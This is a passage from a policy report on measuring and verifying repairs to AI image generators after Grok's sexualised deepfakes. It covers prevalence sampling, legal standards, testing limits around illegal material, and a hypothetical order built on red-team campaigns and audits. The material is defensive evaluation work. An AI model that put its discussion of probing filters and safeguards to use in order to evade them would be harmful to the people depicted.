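Tests before a release can't show what users will do with the system. Prevalence sampling directly measures how often the system fails in use. Someone draws a random sample from all outputs, has a grader classify each one, and multiplies the failing share by the total number of outputs to estimate how many failed.

The sampling has to be random, because complaints reflect much more than the number of failures:

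complaints = failures × share that someone sees × share of those that someone reports

Suppose a repair cuts failures from 10,000 a month to 2,000, while news coverage raises the share of failures that people report from 1% to 5%. Both months produce 100 complaints, so the count doesn't show the improvement. Complaints can also fall to almost nothing while failures increase, if users move from public threads to a private app. Counts of removed posts, such as X's 126 in section 2, have the same weakness.

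A company can sample its own logs, but a simple random sample finds few failures once they are rare. The service in section 1 answers 100 million requests a day, of which a million come near the failure class. If 200 outputs a day are failures, a random sample of 10,000 of that day's outputs would have only about a 2% chance of containing one.

Sampling the two groups separately is more efficient. Suppose the company grades 10,000 outputs from requests near the class and finds two failures, which suggests about 200 failures a day in that group. It also grades 10,000 of the other outputs and finds none. By the rule of three, those 99 million outputs could still include up to 29,700 failures a day. To lower that limit to 200, the company would have to grade about 1.5 million of them without finding a failure. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the program that sorts the requests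 misses any that belong near the class.

Graders would also have to look at pictures that users made in private, which further intrudes on the people shown. The Canadian Commissioner asked the companies to monitor for sexualised deepfakes "in a privacy protective manner". A program could do most of the grading, with a few trained people checking its results, but this would reintroduce the errors discussed in section 4.

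### What outsiders could count on X

Because @Grok answered in public, outsiders could sample its pictures without X's help. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) reports that Grok publicly posted about 4.6 million images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) took its random sample of 20,000 (section 4) from these and used AI to help classify the sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images were sexualised, which CCDH scaled up to 3,002,712 across the full set.

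The random error in that estimate is small. For a sample of 20,000 images, the 95% margin is about 0.7 percentage points, or about 30,000 images in the estimated total. The estimate for children is less precise. CCDH scaled 101 images in the sample up to 23,338, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Classification mistakes and disagreements about the definition could change both figures much more, as section 4 showed.

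The New York Times made its lower estimate from a larger set. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images and another to decide whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They took the total from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, which counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. A share alone would not have shown this fourteenfold increase. If half of Grok's images had been sexualised in both periods, the share would have stayed the same while the number of victims rose sharply.

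Of the three groups, only AI Forensics has published figures from before and after the January limits. The share of images showing minimal attire fell from 53% around New Year to below 10% by 13–14 January (section 4). The Canadian Commissioner describes the later figure as "close to 10%". For the first sample, Bouchaud collected 20,000 images, without selecting for content, that were posted between 25 December and 1 January in response to requests from about 8,500 users. A manual check of 100 images gave proportions similar to the AI model's, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

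AI Forensics doesn't give the size of the second sample, but a fall this large is unlikely to be chance. The timing also fits xAI's statement that it had blocked such requests on @Grok on 8 January. But the users had also changed. Verified users made 22% of the images before X restricted image generation to subscribers, and nearly all afterwards.

That change could in theory explain the whole fall. If 10% of verified users' images had always shown minimal attire, and 65% of everyone else's, the overall share before the restriction would have been 53%. Removing everyone else would have lowered it to 10% without any improvement in the filters. Such a large difference between the two groups seems unlikely, and AI Forensics could check by calculating the share for verified users alone in both samples. A sharp fall in that share would be much better evidence that the filters had improved.

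Outsiders also need X's cooperation to keep counting sexualised images on the platform. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research into these images by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch. An authority that relies on public samples could lose its only independent measurement in the same way.

The most serious limit is that all three estimates cover only pictures @Grok posted in public. Pictures from the other two routes are private by default. Suppose that after a repair, forbidden pictures in public threads fall from 50,000 a day to 2,000, while those in the private app rise from 10,000 to 60,000 because users have moved there. Public samples would show a drop of about 96%, even though the daily total had risen from 60,000 to 62,000.

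Nobody outside xAI knows whether anything like this happened. AI Forensics found that the app and website could still produce far more explicit images (section 4), but did not estimate how many such images people were making. In February, xAI told the Canadian Commissioner that it had about 1.3 million daily users in Canada alone. No public sample includes the pictures they made and kept private.

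## How can an order be written so that compliance can be checked?

None of the orders over Grok named a test that the companies had to pass. An order is easier to check if the authority first decides whether it is demanding a result or an effort. A carrier who promises to deliver a parcel breaks that promise if the parcel doesn't arrive. A doctor usually owes only competent effort, so a patient who stays ill has to show that the treatment was careless. An order that says "you must not generate these images" demands a result, whereas "you must take appropriate measures to prevent them" demands an effort.

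When an order requires a result, one confirmed forbidden picture proves a breach, but the company cannot prove compliance, however many tests come back clean (see section 1).

If an order requires a company to make an effort, the company can use records of its filters, staff and response to complaints to prove that it complied. A forbidden picture alone doesn't prove a violation, because careful companies have failures too. The authority has to compare the company's measures with what a competent company would have done, and it may find that the company complied even though people are still making forbidden pictures.

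Britain's Online Safety Act contains a duty of the second kind. Services must take "proportionate measures" to keep people from encountering the most serious illegal content, according to Mondaq (2026), a site that carries law firms' articles. In January 2026, Ofcom confirmed that X had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images, and kept its investigation open. It is much easier to confirm that measures exist than that they work, as The Guardian's test that month showed (section 2).

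Effort is also hard to judge from a company's own paperwork. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports that X had published three annual risk reports under that law, none of which mentioned Grok. One described the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If accurate, that staffing figure is better evidence about effort than X's ratings, because an outsider can compare it with the number of users.

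An authority can also demand a measurable result, such as "fewer than one failure in 1,000 requests of this kind, with 95% confidence". A company can pass or fail that test, and both sides can work out beforehand how many prompts the test requires. The drawback is that the authority has to say openly that it will tolerate some failures.

### Can a company be ordered to do the impossible?

In Amsterdam, xAI and X argued that nobody can guarantee 100% compliance. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit with no stake in the companies, makes a similar argument, even though X had blocked its research. Its *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argues that providers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when somebody gets around them. The paper's main concern is open-source developers, who can't control what people do with a model after downloading it.

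Large penalties for each failure strengthen this argument. Minnesota's law against "nudify" services allows fines of $500,000 for each unlawful access or download. Suppose a service gets 10,000 requests a day from Minnesota that come near the failure class, and fails on one in 100,000 of them. That rate would be excellent by the standards of the tests in earlier sections, but the service would still fail about 36 times a year and could owe about $18 million.

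A company can achieve zero failures by withdrawing the feature. A manufacturer that can't show its brakes are safe isn't allowed to sell the car on the grounds that perfect brakes are impossible. Because companies can't guarantee zero failures while still offering the feature, there is reason to ask whether it is worth the remaining harm. The company shouldn't be the only one to answer, since other people bear that harm.

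Withdrawal takes a tool away from lawful users (section 8), and some of the people who want forbidden pictures will go elsewhere. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying a Politico report, says nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban began.

An order can combine the two positions by requiring the company to switch the feature off unless it shows by a certain date that failures are below a stated rate. Missing evidence had no such consequence in Canada, where xAI and X refused to suspend the image generator. For sexual images of children, an authority could reasonably refuse to accept any rate above zero and require the company to block all edits of photographs of children, although the company would then have to show that it can recognise such photographs.

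### The legal standards in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has two sets of powers that could apply to a fix order. The first covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and be built into other products. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the EU's AI Office can evaluate such a model, and the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through programming interfaces or source code. Similar powers could have helped the Brazilian, Dutch and Canadian authorities.

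The measures the Commission can demand afterwards are less suitable. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets it request "appropriate measures" to comply with two other articles, but those deal mainly with documentation, copyright and legal representation. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures* lists two further powers. The Commission can request mitigation if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level", and it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A few hundred sexualised images a day probably wouldn't count as a systemic risk, though a much larger number might.

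The second set is newer and fits better. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban on AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the bans began to apply on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

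A system built for this purpose is illegal outright. Any other system, such as a general image generator, breaks the ban only if two things are true:

- The forbidden output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that takes no significant technical modification.
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" that output and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

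This standard covers both a company's effort and the result. Under the regulation's introductory text, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden output. A company therefore needs evidence that its safeguards work, but it doesn't need to reduce that likelihood to zero. The EU chose softer wording than its parliament had wanted. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* describes the parliament's earlier position, which exempted systems with "effective safety measures preventing users from creating such images".

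The regulation gives no figure for "sufficiently", and "reproducible" is also open to argument. If a prompt fails one time in five, the failure is clearly reproducible. If it fails once in 10,000 tries, anyone with a script could reproduce the failure in an afternoon, but a company could argue that no ordinary user would ever see it. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the bans, open for comment until 8 January 2027, and a number in the final version would help both sides.

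The ban on non-consensual images also covers less than the public argument about Grok did. It excludes partly nude pictures that don't show intimate parts, so it probably doesn't cover most pictures of people in bikinis. UA.News cites a fake picture of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini as an example of what caused the outrage behind the ban, but the ban doesn't cover that picture if it showed no more than that. The ban may also exclude most of the "minimal attire" that AI Forensics counted, so a company could comply fully while those counts stayed high.

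The AI Office's investigation powers matter most for checking a repair. The Office has sole responsibility for systems that run inside very large online platforms, and for systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. Grok on X appears to meet the first condition and standalone Grok the second, so one authority could examine every route to Grok. The Office can order a company to give access to a system, explain it and retain data. It can also inspect the company's EU offices and appoint outside experts and auditors. If it finds a breach, it can recover its costs from the company.

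The AI Office can also make a company's promises binding and close the case. It may reopen the case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its promises, or the company's information was incomplete or misleading. The first ground suits generative models well because a new version could be a material change.

Regulators may not use these powers quickly. For systems embedded in large platforms, the European Union starts from the platform's own risk assessments, and X's had left out Grok. National authorities share enforcement, but UA.News reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia still hadn't appointed theirs when the ban began.

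Minnesota's law comes closer to requiring a result. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) describes it as a ban on apps and websites that "allow users to generate non-consensual sexualized imagery". It has been in force since 1 August. xAI calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 such images would owe $50 billion, and it argued that the law could cover images of shirtless men or a satirical picture of two politicians as sumo wrestlers. In September, a federal judge refused to suspend the law because xAI hadn't shown that it would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, so he didn't need to decide whether the law is constitutional.

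xAI also said that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation cases, leading to at least 244 arrests. Under an effort standard, these figures would count in its favour. Under a result standard they prove as little as X's deleted posts did in Brazil.

*UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July the British MP Jess Asato sought an order for "effective and permanent technical measures" to prevent Grok from creating manipulated images of her. She had filed a claim in June for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law, after users made images of her, including a video of her being chloroformed.

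An order that protects one named person is unusually easy to test, because the grader knows who she is and that she doesn't consent. xAI could also block her face and name, which is a much smaller task than recognising every real person. A requirement that the measures be "permanent" is difficult to check, because no test can show that they will survive the next model. The court would have to order repeated tests or accept xAI's promise. If everybody had to bring a claim like this, the courts couldn't hear them all.

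| Legal tool | Standard | What would settle a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act (UK) | "proportionate measures" | A comparison with what similar services do |
| AI Act, Article 93 | "appropriate measures", or mitigation of a systemic risk | An evaluation of the model, and proof that the company took the measures |
| EU ban on nudification | "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" | A reproducible failure, then evidence about the safeguards |
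| Minnesota's law | No service that "allow[s] users to generate" the images, in TechSpot's summary | An unlawful image that a user accessed or downloaded |
| Asato's claim | "effective and permanent technical measures" | One manipulated image of her for a breach, repeated tests for compliance |

### Who may test when the output is a crime?

A tester who gets a model to produce child sexual abuse material has created that material, so the legal obstacle that xAI and X cited in Amsterdam is real.

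US federal law makes it a crime to produce or possess child sexual abuse material, including computer-generated images that a viewer couldn't tell from photographs of a real child. As of 2025, it had no express exception for people who test safeguards. Someone charged with possession has a defence if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed or reported them. That might protect a person who comes across an image by accident, but testers couldn't rely on it when running thousands of prompts.

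In November 2025, the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models for this material. The proposal also covered tests for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images.

The EU's new ban also leaves room for testing. It doesn't apply where national law provides a "without right" defence, which protects people who have a legitimate reason to handle the material. The regulation's introductory text gives red teaming to check compliance with the ban as an example. But the defence has to come from national law, so a tester who is protected in one member state may not be in another. A permission in one country also covers only tests done there, which may not help much if the company's safeguards vary by country.

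Testers without permission can use proxy tests that never produce the illegal picture. For example, they can disconnect the generator and send requests only to the filter that checks prompts. If the filter blocks all of 3,000 randomly chosen forbidden requests, the complete system fails on at most 0.1% of such requests, with 95% confidence, because a request that never reaches the generator can't produce a picture. But if the filter lets 50 through, the testers don't know whether the generator would have refused them or a later filter would have caught the result. Testers need legal advice before they start, because in some countries the request itself may be an offence.

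Another option is to test the parts separately, running an age detector on ordinary photographs of clothed children and a nudity detector on pictures of consenting adults. If the first misses 5% of children and the second misses 2% of nudity, a system that blocks a picture only when both detectors flag it will miss about 6.9% of forbidden pictures, provided that the detectors' errors are independent. They may not be, because a nudity detector trained only on pictures of adults could do worse on children, and separate tests would not show this.

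Testers can also use a harmless stand-in for the whole combination, as Creţu and colleagues did with children wearing glasses. This can show that a model combines things it learned separately, which is a reason to distrust a repair that relies on the model not combining them. It can't give the failure rate for the illegal material, because the company's safeguards aren't designed to block the stand-in.

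The Brazilian inspectors' method uses pictures of an adult colleague to test whether a system will undress a real person. A failure also suggests a risk to children, since a system that undresses adults without checking consent has one fewer barrier to undressing children. A pass is only weak evidence that the system would refuse to undress a child. To test for that failure, an authority will need an authorised tester or will have to rely on proxies and accept a weaker conclusion.

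### How a car regulator checked a repair

Car regulators have more practice checking whether a software repair worked. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because the controls on its Autopilot driver-assistance system might not be enough to stop drivers from misusing it. The remedy was a software update that added warnings and checks on whether drivers were paying attention. In April 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation, called a recall query, into whether that remedy was adequate.

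NHTSA gave several reasons. Cars that already had the update had crashed, 20 of them by the following month, and the agency's preliminary tests of updated cars had raised concerns. Tesla had also said that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. Tesla had since released other updates that seemed to address the same problem, and NHTSA wanted to know why they weren't part of the recall.

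The 20 crashes show that the update didn't prevent every crash, but nobody had promised that it would. To tell whether crashes became rarer, we would need to know how far the updated cars had driven and how often cars crashed before the update. The opt-in is a more serious weakness, because a safeguard that users can switch off won't stop someone who wants to misuse the system, however well it performs in tests when switched on. An authority checking an image generator should look for the same weakness, such as a setting that turns the filter off.

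Since 2021, NHTSA has also required manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems, so it doesn't depend on victims to complain. Nobody checking Grok had such reports, and a picture in a private chat is easier to miss than a crash. A fix order could similarly require the company to report every confirmed failure, along with the version and route that produced it.

The query was still open more than a year later, and opening it was not a finding that the remedy had failed. An AI company may replace its model twice in that time, so an authority that wants a quicker answer should decide on the tests before the company announces its repair.

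### An order with numbers

The order described here is hypothetical, and a real authority could choose other figures. Suppose a company has an image generator with three access routes, and a complaint file holds 40 prompts that made it produce realistic nude pictures of real people. The authority will let the feature stay on if the company passes the following steps.

Before anyone sees a result, the authority fixes the grader and writes down what counts as a failure, including the borderline cases. It also registers every planned test, so that the company can't run several and submit the best. Kaur points to medicine, where disasters such as thalidomide led to a requirement that trials be large enough and registered in advance. Kaur argues that with the same discipline, a laboratory would know what it may claim before it runs the test.

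The testers upload pictures of consenting adult volunteers. Two people grade every output. At ten seconds per picture, each grader needs about 34 hours to grade 12,300 pictures, so the testers don't need to rely on an automated grader at this stage.

The testers re-run all 40 known failures, sending each prompt 60 times on every route, for a total of 7,200 attempts. If a prompt still fails one time in 20, 60 tries have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure.

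**Test fresh prompts on each route.** The authority draws new requests near the failure class, partly from the company's logs and partly from its own writers, and doesn't show the selection to the company's engineers. It wants a bound of 0.1% on all three routes at once, with 95% confidence. To get that, it divides the permitted 5% chance of error by three:

*n* = ln(0.05/3) / ln(1 − 0.001) ≈ 4,093

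About 4,100 prompts per route, or 12,300 in total, are therefore enough if none produces a failure. With 3,000 per route, each bound would hold with 95% confidence on its own, but the guaranteed confidence that all three hold would be only 85%. The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent and the graders catch every failure. If the graders catch 95% of failures, the test needs about 4,300 prompts per route, and if many prompts are rewordings of one another, it could need nearly twice as many.

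As in section 3, a test that allows no failures often rejects good systems. A system that fails on 0.01% of requests would pass on all three routes only 29% of the time. Using about 9,340 prompts per route and allowing up to three failures on each gives the same bound, and that system would then pass 96% of the time. The company should probably pay for the extra prompts, since it benefits from them.

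The order can require adaptive campaigns with a positive control. Eight independent teams get 200 hours each. The authority randomly assigns five teams to the positive control, which is the old system with only the 40 reported prompts blocked, and three to the repaired system. The teams don't know which system they have.

Suppose all five teams break the control and none of the other three finds a failure. By the calculation in section 5, we can be 95% confident that such a team breaks a system as weak as the control at least 55% of the time. If the repaired system were that weak, the chance of all three teams failing would be at most 0.45³, or about 9%. An authority that initially thought the repair was equally likely to be as weak as the control or unbreakable by any team should now put the chance that it is that weak at about 8%. This supports the weaker form of "closed", with 200 hours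 of skilled work as the stated effort. If several teams also fail to break the control, the main conclusion is that the authority needs better teams.

The order can require an outside auditor to draw a random sample of 10,000 outputs each month from real requests near the failure class, in proportion to each route's use, and have them graded. If two are failures, the upper confidence bound on that month's failure rate is about 0.06%. Unlike the earlier tests, this sample includes requests that people have invented since the repair, but it still depends on the company's sorting program (section 9).

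**Set a rule for reopening the case.** Seven or more failures in a monthly sample would reopen it. A system that fails at the permitted limit of 0.1% would produce ten on average, and would trigger the rule within two months 98% of the time. A system that fails at 0.02% would trigger it by chance in only about one year in 20. The authority would also reopen the case in these situations:

- One of the 40 prompts works again after an update.
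- Somebody publishes a new way to produce the failure, and the testers can reproduce it.
- The company changes the model, or adds a feature or a route, without repeating the tests.
- The company turns out to have withheld a failed test.

When a case reopens, the company must switch off the affected feature until the feature passes again. Without that rule, the company could keep it running for as long as the dispute lasted.

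| Step | Claim that a pass supports |
|---|---|
| Definition and grader | None alone, but the other claims depend on it |
| 7,200 re-runs | The reported prompts rarely or never work now |
| 12,300 fresh prompts | Bounded below 0.1% on each route, for requests like those tested |
| Eight adaptive campaigns | Closed within 200 hours of skilled effort, with some doubt |
| Monthly samples | Bounded in real use, for that month |
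| Reopening rule | None alone, but it limits how long an outdated claim can stand |

To claim that it "reduced" the failure rate, the company would also need to run the fresh prompts on the old system. No step supports the claim that the failure class is "closed" in the strict sense, so an authority that requires strict closure should order the company to withdraw the function.

The re-runs and fresh prompts would fit into the five business days that Brazil gave X if the authority had prepared them beforehand. The adaptive campaigns take five weeks at 40 hours a week. An authority in a hurry could keep the feature off for those five weeks, or allow it to run after the first three steps and accept that a determined user may find failures the teams haven't yet had time to look for.
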